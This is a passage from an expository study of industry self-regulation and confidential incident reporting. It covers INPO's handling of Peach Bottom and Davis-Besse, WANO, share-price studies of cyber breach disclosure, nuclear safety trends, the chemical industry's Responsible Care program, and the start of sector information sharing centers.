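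Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send it every evaluation report on the company's reactors, and the company instructed INPO to do so in November 1984. NEIL also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can cost a utility money even if its executives don't care what their peers think. Because NEIL needs to see the evaluations to use them this way, the confidentiality of INPO's findings has always had exceptions.

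If a utility ignored INPO, the NRC would probably learn of its weaknesses sooner or later and could close the plant. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper on worker safety for a federal commission, describes the NRC as ensuring that plants meet the conditions of their licenses and INPO as helping them reach a higher standard. It is difficult to say how much influence INPO would have without the NRC, because INPO has always operated alongside it.

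Conditions in the industry also made it easier for utilities to be candid than it would be elsewhere. James Ellis, who led INPO for several years, writes in slides on the organization that these conditions include utilities being regional companies with less competition, using essentially identical technology, and having no secrets or intellectual property to protect. A utility that admitted a fault lost few customers to its peers, since a household in Philadelphia could not buy its electricity from a rival in Chicago. In the terms of Gordon and colleagues' model, the partner could learn from the report but had little opportunity to profit from it.

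### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is the best-documented test of these pressures. INPO knew of serious problems there for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant. Rees uses the case as an example of what INPO does when a member resists. Much of the record comes from a letter, marked private and confidential, that Pate wrote on January 11, 1988, to the Philadelphia Electric board committee that oversaw the company's nuclear plants.

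INPO's evaluation team found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront people who fell short of standards. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to Everett beforehand that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". Because the executives were defensive at the meeting that followed, Pate sent a special letter, and a small team returned in April 1986 to check on progress. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

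The NRC was also worried. In June 1986 it sent the company its own assessment, which criticized complacency and sloppy work, and proposed a $200,000 fine over the control rods. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. The NRC also made some of its concern public. According to Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group that has compiled a chronology of the plant, NRC officials told a congressional committee in July 1986 that Peach Bottom was one of the ten most hazardous plants in the country. The public could therefore have learned from the regulator, though not from INPO, that the plant was in trouble.

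On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. Operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned this from General Electric engineers, six of whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. The engineers first told Philadelphia Electric's management, then went to the NRC when that achieved nothing.

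INPO had identified the managers' failings but had not discovered the most alarming consequence, that operators were sleeping on duty, and it had raised the plant's rating about five months before the shutdown. Its evaluators visited for a couple of weeks at a time, and operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of visitors. The contractors were there on every shift. In terms of the five-firm example, a periodic inspection has a fairly low chance of catching misconduct that people can suspend during a visit, although it may be much better at finding worn equipment or outdated procedures.

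Philadelphia Electric also withheld information from INPO after the shutdown. The company's lawyers had collected a stack of interview records about seven inches thick. INPO and a panel of five industry advisers, which it had formed at Everett's request, heard that conditions before the shutdown had been worse than the company had told them. On December 4, 1987, a panel member asked the company to let INPO see the records, and the company refused. Pate telephoned three days later and insisted that a safety organization had an inherent right to know the facts. After a long conversation, Philadelphia Electric let an INPO manager read the records at the company's headquarters.

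Interviewees had described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there with the reactors running. They also described video games, rubber band fights and the crew throwing a quality inspector out of the room. These were allegations, and the company had not analyzed them in writing. But it had told less than this to the body whose purpose was to receive such information, even though the plant was already shut and the company had much less left to hide.

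In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the root of the problem was in the company's headquarters. On September 14 the company's managers appeared before the NRC's commissioners in a public meeting and, according to Pate, gave the impression that the problems were mostly confined to the plant. INPO had concluded the opposite but did not correct them in public. Its silence probably did little damage, because a senior NRC official had already voiced the same concern to a member of the panel, and the commissioners rejected the company's account. With a less alert regulator, a confidential adviser's silence could let a misleading account stand.

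Pate's January letter went further than INPO's usual practice. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that nobody at headquarters appeared to have lost a job over it, although several people at the plant had. He doubted that the company's reorganization would work because most of the managers were the same. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues.

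The letter soon became public. TMIA records that Austin resigned on February 3 and Everett retired on April 13, and attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. That is plausible, since Pate had told the board plainly that its senior managers were responsible. But by then the plant had been closed for ten months and replacement electricity was costing about $5 million a month, so the directors might have acted without INPO. The letter very probably affected how soon they acted and whom they blamed.

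The plant stayed shut for more than two years. A newspaper estimated the total cost by October 1989 at about $250 million, including $168 million for replacement power. The NRC's $1.25 million fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988), but it was only half a percent of that total. The shutdown hurt the utility far more than the fine did, and only the NRC could order it.

INPO never expelled Philadelphia Electric. It first used milder measures, such as early evaluations, private letters and meetings with executives, and then went directly to the directors. These measures kept the company in the system but did not change its conduct between 1984 and the shutdown. Pate's letter mentions a table of issues that had recurred every year from 1984 to 1987.

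Outsiders had difficulty getting the same records. TMIA reports that in September 1988, after months of failing to persuade the company, Pennsylvania's government ordered it and INPO to release their files on the plant. The company appealed, and the state gained access to confidential material only under an agreement in February 1989, two months before the NRC voted to allow a restart. The plant's co-owners had sued Philadelphia Electric in July 1988 over the cost of the shutdown, even though they were fellow INPO members. Lawsuits like this make companies cautious about candor.

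### What Rees's study can support

Peach Bottom became widely known among academics through Rees's book, which remains the standard account of INPO. According to Stoneturn Consultants, who admired the book, Rees began investigating the industry after moving near a nuclear plant. He interviewed people in the industry, at INPO and at the NRC, read what documents he could, and concluded that the industry's self-regulation had been a surprising success.

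Interviews are good evidence of how INPO works. Executives can explain why a low rating embarrassed them, and evaluators can describe how they approach a plant manager who disagrees. If people in different companies and at the regulator describe the same pressures, a reader can be fairly confident that they exist. An outside observer with only the public record would probably not have discovered that ratings were compared in front of the chief executives.

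Interviews are weaker evidence of how much the members report. An engineer who kept an event from INPO has no reason to tell a visiting professor about it, and a utility executive or INPO official may believe that reporting is more complete than it is. Philadelphia Electric's conduct in 1987 shows that a member could hold back a great deal. INPO learned of that case only because the NRC had closed the plant and other people had begun to talk, so the case does not show how many smaller events a member might have kept to itself.

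Researchers also need INPO's consent to see its records or interview its staff. Stoneturn Consultants, writing for a presidential commission, could not get a meeting with anyone at INPO in the eight weeks they had. The short deadline may explain this. They still described the industry's self-regulation as impressive, based largely on documents and interviews with others. An organization that controls access to its records can influence what outsiders write about it, without misleading anyone, by helping some people and not others.

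A harder problem is that Rees studied only one industry, and self-regulation lasted there. Ellis mentions that several others, including medicine, refining and oil and gas exploration, have explored creating their own INPO. Studying why some of them did not go ahead, or did so in a weaker form, could show which of INPO's features are necessary. In the US nuclear industry, peer inspections, ratings, insurance and a strict regulator all arrived within a few years of one another. The NRC's new reporting rules, better control room simulators and revised emergency procedures came in the same period. Safety indicators improved over those years, as the next section discusses, but this case alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

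The case shows that rivals can keep a confidential pool of incident reports running for decades and persuade one another to submit to inspection, which is more than the simplest economic models predict. Readers can accept this part of Rees's account even if they doubt his judgment of INPO's success.

### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor found a cavity in the steel head about the size of a football. Water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and eaten the steel away over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick held back the reactor's pressure at that spot. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped through the top of the reactor. Nobody was hurt, but it was one of the most serious near misses at a US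 plant since Three Mile Island.

The plant had warnings from elsewhere. The NRC had written to utilities about boric acid corrosion in 1988, after leaks damaged equipment at other plants. French engineers had found cracks in similar nozzles in 1991, and inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in early 2001. That August the NRC asked plants of this type to report on their nozzles. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let the reactor run until February 2002, weeks past the date its staff had wanted. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections.

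INPO's evaluators visited the plant during the years when acid was corroding the reactor head, but neither they nor the NRC inspectors stationed there revealed the damage. Because INPO does not publish its evaluation reports, outsiders can't readily tell whether its teams overlooked the deposits on the head, noticed them and accepted the company's explanation, or criticized the managers in private, as they had at Peach Bottom. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. Better-trained evaluators might have seen the deposits, but a private warning that the company ignored would point to the weakness of INPO's sanctions.

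Peer review has particular difficulty catching slow problems that a plant's staff have come to regard as normal. Boric acid deposits were a familiar nuisance at plants of this kind, and a visiting engineer who had cleaned them up at their own plant might not have found them alarming. The shared experience that makes peer inspectors credible can also give them the same blind spots as the people they inspect. The NRC's failure shows that outside inspectors can miss such problems too.

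INPO responded with a significant operating experience report later in 2002 and *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004. An advisory group that included a former head of the NRC's staff and a manager from another FirstEnergy plant helped write the *Principles*. The document traces Davis-Besse and similar events to problems that developed gradually, often because of the culture at the plant. It calls for staff to know the lessons of significant events elsewhere and be committed to not repeating those events, and for regulators and other overseers to receive complete and forthright information.

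These are sensible aims, but the document only encourages managers to compare their practices with the principles, without prescribing how. In 2002 there was nobody with both the authority and the motive to look under the deposits. INPO had described the hazard in general terms in its notices and had visited the plant periodically, but neither led the company to inspect that piece of steel properly.

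### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The 1986 Chernobyl accident repeated the pattern of Three Mile Island in a different political system. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial fuel melt in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The Soviet authorities did not make sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood either lesson. This happened without any commercial rivalry, because the state treated failures as secrets and withheld them even from its own plants.

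Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. It works through regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London, and INPO's headquarters hosts the Atlanta center. Like INPO, it circulates event reports, sends teams of peers to inspect plants and keeps their findings confidential. Doing this is difficult because the companies and state enterprises involved answer to different governments and speak different languages. Even so, Eastern and Western operators could exchange reports through it before the Cold War had fully ended.

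Unlike INPO, WANO has no single regulator to back it and no insurer that covers all its members. Tokyo Electric, which operated the Fukushima plant, was a member when the tsunami struck in March 2011, but membership had not led it to protect its backup power against a wave of that size. Later that year, WANO's members agreed to hold peer reviews every four years instead of every six. In 2012 the Japanese industry set up a new safety institute modeled on INPO, which suggests that industry leaders thought WANO could not replace strong pressure at home.

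### Searching the pool in 2026

INPO's current database, the Industry Reporting and Information System, grew out of the equipment database INPO took over in 1982. Engineers planning a repair can search it for earlier failures of the same component, and analysts can look for trends across the country's plants. INPO also exchanges event reports with WANO, so a US plant can receive a graded notice about a failure abroad.

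The public record has grown alongside INPO's confidential pool. Since the early 1980s the NRC has searched plants' mandatory event reports for "precursors", events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor core if something else had gone wrong. Its first study covered 1969 to 1979, and the agency still runs the program and publishes the results. The nuclear industry thus has a public system for its more serious near misses, while the confidential pool covers the many smaller ones and the frank opinions of peers. What the public learns depends on where the NRC sets the threshold and on plants reporting the events that cross it.

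INPO also worked with the NRC on its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a public document completed in August 2025 for other governments to review at a meeting in Vienna in April 2026. INPO wrote the part on how the industry maintains and improves safety. The United States, which relies partly on self-regulation, thus has the self-regulator describe its own work, although other governments can question that description under the convention.

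After more than four decades, the industry has a problem that Kelly and Dunn did not have. Plants need to find the right part of the decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance they have accumulated (Patel, 2026, *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*). Software that can read free-text reports may help an engineer find a similar case described in different words. But it can search only what plants have reported, and somebody at the plant must still decide to act on the result.

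## Statistical studies of disclosure costs and self-regulation

The worked examples above assumed that a company loses 10 by announcing an incident. Researchers can estimate the actual loss from share prices, because investors who expect an incident to cost a company money will pay less for its shares once they hear of it. Researchers can also use records of shutdowns, accidents and pollution to check whether industries that supervise themselves become safer.

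### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of an announcement with an event study, a method from financial research. They first use a period of ordinary trading to estimate how a company's shares move with the market. For the days around the announcement, they then subtract the return that this estimate predicts from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

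Here β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market does not move. If β is 1.2, α is close to zero and the market rises by 1 percent, the shares should rise by 1.2 percent. If they fall by 1 percent instead, the abnormal return is −2.2 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the effect for one company, and averaging over many companies reduces the influence of unrelated news about any one of them.

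*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the limits of event studies. They work only for publicly traded companies and for incidents announced on a publicly known date, and the period studied must be short enough to contain no other important news. They measure the cost investors expect, which may differ from the eventual cost, and they omit breaches that are never announced.

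Two further problems bias these studies' estimates of the first-discloser penalty in opposite directions. When a company announces a breach, investors also learn about damage it would have suffered even if it had kept quiet, such as repair costs, so the fall in its share price includes more than the penalty for disclosing. But companies may announce mainly their milder incidents, in which case the average fall is smaller than the one that would have followed the incidents they hid.

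### Announced security breaches

Early results suggested that disclosure was costly. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, studied 66 breaches from 1996 to 2001 and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days. The average loss was about $1.65 billion, so very large companies must have strongly influenced the average. Over the same two days, shares of companies that sell security products gained 1.36 percent. Symantec, Gal-Or and Ghose's example of a firm that benefits from pooled knowledge, could therefore also benefit when other firms' breaches became public.

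Later studies have mostly found weaker effects. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significantly negative returns, either overall or by type of breach, company or period. Campbell and colleagues (2003), who introduced the method to this field, found a marked fall in share prices only when a breach exposed confidential data.

The most careful recent study is *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers narrowed more than 100,000 news headlines to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.74 or 0.89 percent over three days, depending on the method used to estimate the normal return.

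Maréchal and colleagues could not distinguish the average fall from zero after correcting for two problems with the usual statistical test. They argue that these problems make the test too generous, so a fall of that size looks unlikely to be chance. First, prices swing more widely around an incident than in the quiet months used for comparison, so a chance movement can look exceptional. Second, companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to resemble one another, and their shares move together, so 167 incidents provide less information than 167 independent cases would.

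Data breaches stood out among the types of incident, with a loss of about 1.3 percent. This agrees with an earlier finding by Campbell and colleagues, but in the full sample it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Because the researchers tested eleven types of incident, at least one would be likely to reach that level by chance. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, also report larger losses at firms from which society expects more data privacy, which makes it more plausible that exposed data matters.

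Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report cybersecurity incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers all 54 reports filed under the rule by November 2025. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07 percent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it.

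Small companies accounted for nearly all of the fall. Those worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49 percent on average, while larger ones gained 0.43 percent. Block did not subtract the movement of the market, so these are not abnormal returns, and he counted repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents. A legal duty to report should reduce the bias toward mild incidents, but companies still decide what is important enough to file. They also filed some reports that were not required. *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2025), a review by the law firm Debevoise, describes a flurry of filings in early 2024 from companies stating that their incidents had not materially affected their finances.

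Announcing an ordinary breach seems to cost a large listed company at most about 1 percent of its market value, and perhaps nothing noticeable. A small company could lose a considerably larger share, perhaps because a single incident affects more of its business. But even 1 percent of a $10 billion company is $100 million, so its executives might still prefer to say nothing.

The damage may also appear more clearly in a company's accounts than in its share price. Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched 338 incidents at US public companies with similar companies in the same industries and compared their finances from a year before the incident to a year after. The attacked companies spent more on operations and equipment, took on more liabilities and earned less. Ransomware, which locks a victim's systems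 to extort payment, mostly reduced earnings by interrupting business. Confidentiality would not have prevented most of these costs, because they came from the attack rather than its announcement.

### Attacks that companies withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, tried to measure what the studies of announced breaches leave out. They collected 276 attacks on 156 US listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They classed an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders found out, or at the same time, and as withheld if the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until someone else discovered it. A third group consists of attacks that outsiders discovered and the company described as immaterial.

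| | Disclosed | Withheld | Immaterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Abnormal return, from one trading day before the news to three after | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Abnormal return, from one trading day before the news to 30 after | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Severity on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 | 18.6 |

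A company worth $10 billion would lose about $72 million in market value in the month after news of an attack if it had disclosed the attack, and $356 million if it had withheld it. The loss after disclosed attacks is too small to distinguish from zero. Withheld attacks were also slightly more severe on an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Companies later published their own damage estimates for 32 attacks. These averaged 1.81 percent of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

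Amir and colleagues used these returns to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company speaks. They started from Dye's model, in which a silent company's share price already reflects some chance that it is hiding something. A manager therefore compares the fall that would follow disclosure with the discount that the company already suffers for its silence. The two are equal at a threshold:

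threshold loss = probability that a silent company is hiding an attack × average loss from hidden attacks

Managers disclose losses smaller than the threshold and hide larger ones. If the disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, their average is half the threshold. The average disclosed loss was 0.72 percent, so the threshold is about 1.44 percent. Dividing that by the 3.56 percent average loss from withheld attacks gives a probability of 0.40. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40 percent chance one has happened.

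Without the assumption of an even spread, we can conclude only that the threshold is at least as large as the average disclosed loss, which puts the probability at 20 percent or more. Dye's model also assumes that investors never discover a hidden attack. Amir and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that discovery is rare, but it fits their data poorly because somebody discovered every withheld attack in the sample.

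The withheld attacks that outsiders discover may not be typical. Stolen card numbers turn up in fraudulent purchases and hackers boast about large thefts, so the worst attacks are probably the easiest to find, and the 3.56 percent loss could overstate how severe withheld attacks usually are. Part of the loss may also reflect investors' worry about what else managers have hidden. Amir and colleagues tested for this and still found that companies withhold the more severe attacks, but separating the effect of an attack from the effect of hiding it is difficult when every withheld attack in the data was eventually exposed.

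In the earlier example, hiding an incident cost a firm twice as much as announcing it if the truth came out. In these returns, the loss is about five times as large as after an announcement, but an unknown part of that gap exists because the hidden attacks were worse. Concealment therefore seems costly when it fails, but no particular multiple deserves much weight.

The companies that kept quiet also fit the theory, as they had fewer analysts watching them, weaker internal controls and more entrenched managers. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same researchers, says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably litigation, since lawsuits follow almost automatically once an attack is public. If so, the main deterrent to disclosure is legal risk, and keeping incidents secret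 from customers would not be enough to remove it.

Managers appear to know that withheld attacks will hurt the share price. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before the news came out at companies that had withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to do this when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when they could decide for themselves. This is some of the better evidence that a clear legal duty changes behavior, because the laws differ between states and the managers did not choose them to suit a particular attack.

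### How one accident affected other nuclear companies

After the Three Mile Island accident, investors blamed the technology as well as the company. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* recounts that General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, cut its dividend and warned its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) found significant losses in the shares of other US utilities, particularly companies that had nuclear plants or planned to build them.

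In *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*, Aktar (2005) found that utilities with more nuclear capacity lost more, as did those with reactors near large cities and those already in trouble with the NRC. Investors evidently thought a company with a poor record of regulatory compliance was more likely to have the next accident or to suffer from stricter rules.

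Studies of the accident disagree on how to interpret the share prices. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* cautions that the method Bowen and colleagues used can mislead. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found that utilities' β was much the same before and after the accident, and treats a nuclear accident as a risk specific to one firm. An unchanged β is compatible with a fall in share prices, because a share can drop once when investors expect higher costs and then follow the market as closely as before.

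Accidents do not hurt rivals in every industry. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, gasoline prices rose sharply. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, examined the shares of 25 other oil companies over the fifteen trading days after the spill and concluded that investors took the higher prices as good news for them, despite the prospect of tougher regulation. Other nuclear utilities had no comparable gain in 1979, because regulators set their prices and customers of General Public Utilities could not switch to them.

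The nuclear evidence supports Rees and Devanney's account of INPO's origins, in which each utility had a financial stake in how the others behaved. The accident was too public to show whether this shared stake also led utilities to keep near misses out of the news.

### Did nuclear plants become safer after 1979?

US nuclear plants improved greatly in the two decades after the accident. In 1980 a typical reactor's protection system shut it down unexpectedly about seven times for every 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By 1990 this had fallen to once or twice, and since about 2000 the typical reactor has had no such shutdown in most years. NRC staff also count "significant events", the more serious failures that plants report. They recorded more than two per reactor in 1985, about one for every two reactors in 1990, and only a handful across more than 100 reactors in 2000.

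A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produced as a share of the most it could have produced. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average was 56 percent in 1980, 58 percent in 1985, 66 percent in 1990, 77 percent in 1995 and 88 percent in 2000. It has stayed close to 90 percent or above since then.

A plant cannot easily hide shutdowns or lost output, because the grid loses a large source of power at once when a reactor stops. Counts of reported events are less reliable, because the NRC's reporting rule changed in the early 1980s and staff must judge which events are significant. None of these series directly measures the risk of a severe accident. A plant can run for years without a shutdown while acid eats into its reactor head, as happened at Davis-Besse.

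The trends do not show how much INPO contributed, because every US utility with a nuclear plant joined at the start, leaving no US plants outside it for comparison. *Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examines the reduction in the risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island, but no comparison of the years before and after the accident can separate the effects of INPO, the regulator and the fright that the accident gave every operator.

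Separate evidence suggests that regulation matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors that had longer reviews before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events, after adjusting for many other differences. Longer reviews may have forced improvements in design or procedures, or given owners more time to train their staff. Newer designs, which would have been safer anyway, may also have received longer reviews.

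Experience would probably have reduced shutdowns without any change in supervision. Many US reactors were only a few years old in 1980, and new plants have more faults while their operators learn how they behave. Several weak plants also closed in the 1990s, which raised the average performance of those that remained.

Owners also had financial reasons to improve. Raising a 1,000-megawatt reactor's capacity factor from 58 to 88 percent adds about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the owner would earn nearly $80 million more. Utilities shortened their refueling stops and ran reactors for longer between them. This increased output and reduced the number of restarts, during which equipment is more likely to malfunction. Some of the fall in shutdowns was therefore a by-product of running the plants more profitably.

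### What the sale of nuclear plants shows

The best-known attempt to separate these influences concerns ownership. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. A utility under price regulation could usually recover its costs from customers, but the new owners sold power at market prices and lost that income whenever a reactor was idle. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

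*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in safety at plants that utilities sold with the change over the same period at plants they kept. In an invented example, shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale is the extra fall of 0.1, because the fall of 0.3 that both groups shared was presumably caused by something that affected every plant.

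In Hausman's data, the sold plants did no worse on safety and may have done better. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the plants produced more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman attributes the results to the fact that an independent owner loses a lot of money when a safety problem keeps a reactor closed. She stresses that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can close plants, and that an owner about to retire a plant might stop making repairs.

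*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) reexamined the result for emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment in reply. There is still little sign of the deterioration that policymakers feared, but the case for an improvement is weaker.

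Hausman's design is useful for studying ownership, but it cannot measure INPO's effect. The sold plants and the others were all INPO members, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes whatever INPO did for both. It also removes the effect of national regulation and of anything else all the plants had in common.

The study does help with the narrower question of whether INPO depended on the lack of competition between utilities, to which Ellis attributed part of the industry's candor. The sales brought competition to half of the plants. If INPO had depended entirely on the lack of competition, one might expect the sold plants to have shared less and eventually performed worse, but they did not perform worse. However, shutdowns are only an indirect sign of what plants tell one another, and the new owners may have kept sharing because an accident anywhere would still have threatened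 all their reactors.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a similar approach with weaker enforcement. In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted a program called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. Its members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which published only the combined results.

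Unlike INPO, the early program sent no teams to inspect members' plants. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, noted that the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. They had good data for checking performance, because a 1986 federal law requires many plants, owned by members and nonmembers alike, to report their toxic chemical releases each year, and the government publishes the figures.

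King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and classed a plant as dirtier than its peers if it released more than they estimated was normal for its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the program, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox interpreted this as opportunism, since a poor performer could benefit from the program's reputation without following its codes.

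The larger companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that their size and type of business do not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics that lead companies to join. From 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap equaled about four years of reductions.

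*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that membership reduced accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. The effect is surprisingly large, and they estimated it with the same statistical approach they used in the study that found more pollution.

Shared reputation could explain why members would control accidents but not emissions. An explosion at one plant makes the news and, as Barnett and King's work on the industry suggests, can turn the public against every company in it. Routine solvent releases seldom attract attention beyond the neighborhood. Members therefore had a strong common interest in preventing one another's accidents but a much weaker one in reducing one another's pollution, and the program had no penalties to compensate for the weaker interest.

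Better record-keeping may explain part of the pollution result. Plants estimate their own releases, so a company that takes its codes seriously might count them more thoroughly and appear dirtier. This objection applies less to the accident figures, because more thorough reporting would make members look worse, and their figures were better.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared which companies joined four self-regulation programs run by trade associations. Companies that polluted more than their peers tended to join programs without a credible threat of expulsion, while a forestry program that did expel members attracted cleaner ones. Sanctions may therefore work partly by discouraging poor performers from joining, which would not help an industry whose worst companies most need to be members.

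In the mid-2000s the chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The nearest comparison is ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside auditors, and many chemical companies chose a combined certificate for both. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US plants and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. Plants seeking a certificate may already have been better managed, although the study accounted for each plant's past emissions and compliance.

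This finding supports outside inspection, but the effect of inspection is hard to isolate in the chemical program because the association also began publishing individual companies' results and added security requirements after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If members improved in those years, it would be hard to tell whether the audits or the publicity caused the improvement. The auditors also checked whether a company had a system for managing risks, not how many accidents it had or whether it disclosed them.

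### Confidentiality apart from inspection and sanctions

INPO and the early Responsible Care program both kept individual members' results from the public, so confidentiality cannot explain the difference in their records. INPO inspected plants, compared executives in front of their peers and was backed by a regulator that could close a reactor. Responsible Care relied on companies to assess themselves. This contrast suggests that inspection and sanctions mattered, but the two industries differ in many other ways. The fall in chemical accidents also shows that self-regulation without strong enforcement can sometimes achieve a good deal.

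Confidentiality may still make inspections more effective, because engineers may speak openly to INPO evaluators only if their conversations will not appear in a newspaper. To test this, a researcher would need to vary confidentiality while keeping inspections the same, for example by publishing the ratings of half the plants and comparing what evaluators later learned from each group. INPO has never done this, and the studies of shutdowns, ownership and pollution all measure outcomes that depend on many things besides candor.

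The studies of share prices bear more directly on what a confidential pool might keep from the public. In Amir and colleagues' data, companies already withheld the attacks that hurt their shares most when they thought they could, so a pool would hide little more in those cases. The public could lose news of incidents like the 143 that companies announced themselves. Investors barely reacted to those announcements, so reporting such incidents only to a pool would do little to protect a company's share price, but a company might still do it to avoid lawsuits.

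Companies with more analysts watching them disclosed more. This fits the earlier example, in which a firm's decision to announce an incident depended on the chance of discovery. That chance may affect what the public learns more than a pool's promise of secrecy does.

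## Audits and surveys of the sector information sharing centers

Banks compete with one another far more than US nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO, yet since 1999 they have exchanged confidential reports about cyberattacks through a common center. Retailers, hospitals, airlines and power companies now have similar centers. The US government also runs its own system for exchanging such information, and its auditors publish how many participants it has and how much they contribute, which INPO does not.

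### Origins, members and money

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting the systems the country depends on, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Because private companies owned most of these systems, the directive told officials to encourage the companies to set up a center that would gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and the government. It described a single center but left the design to the companies, which set up one for each sector. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened in October 1999. Retailers set up theirs in 2014, after thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from Target.

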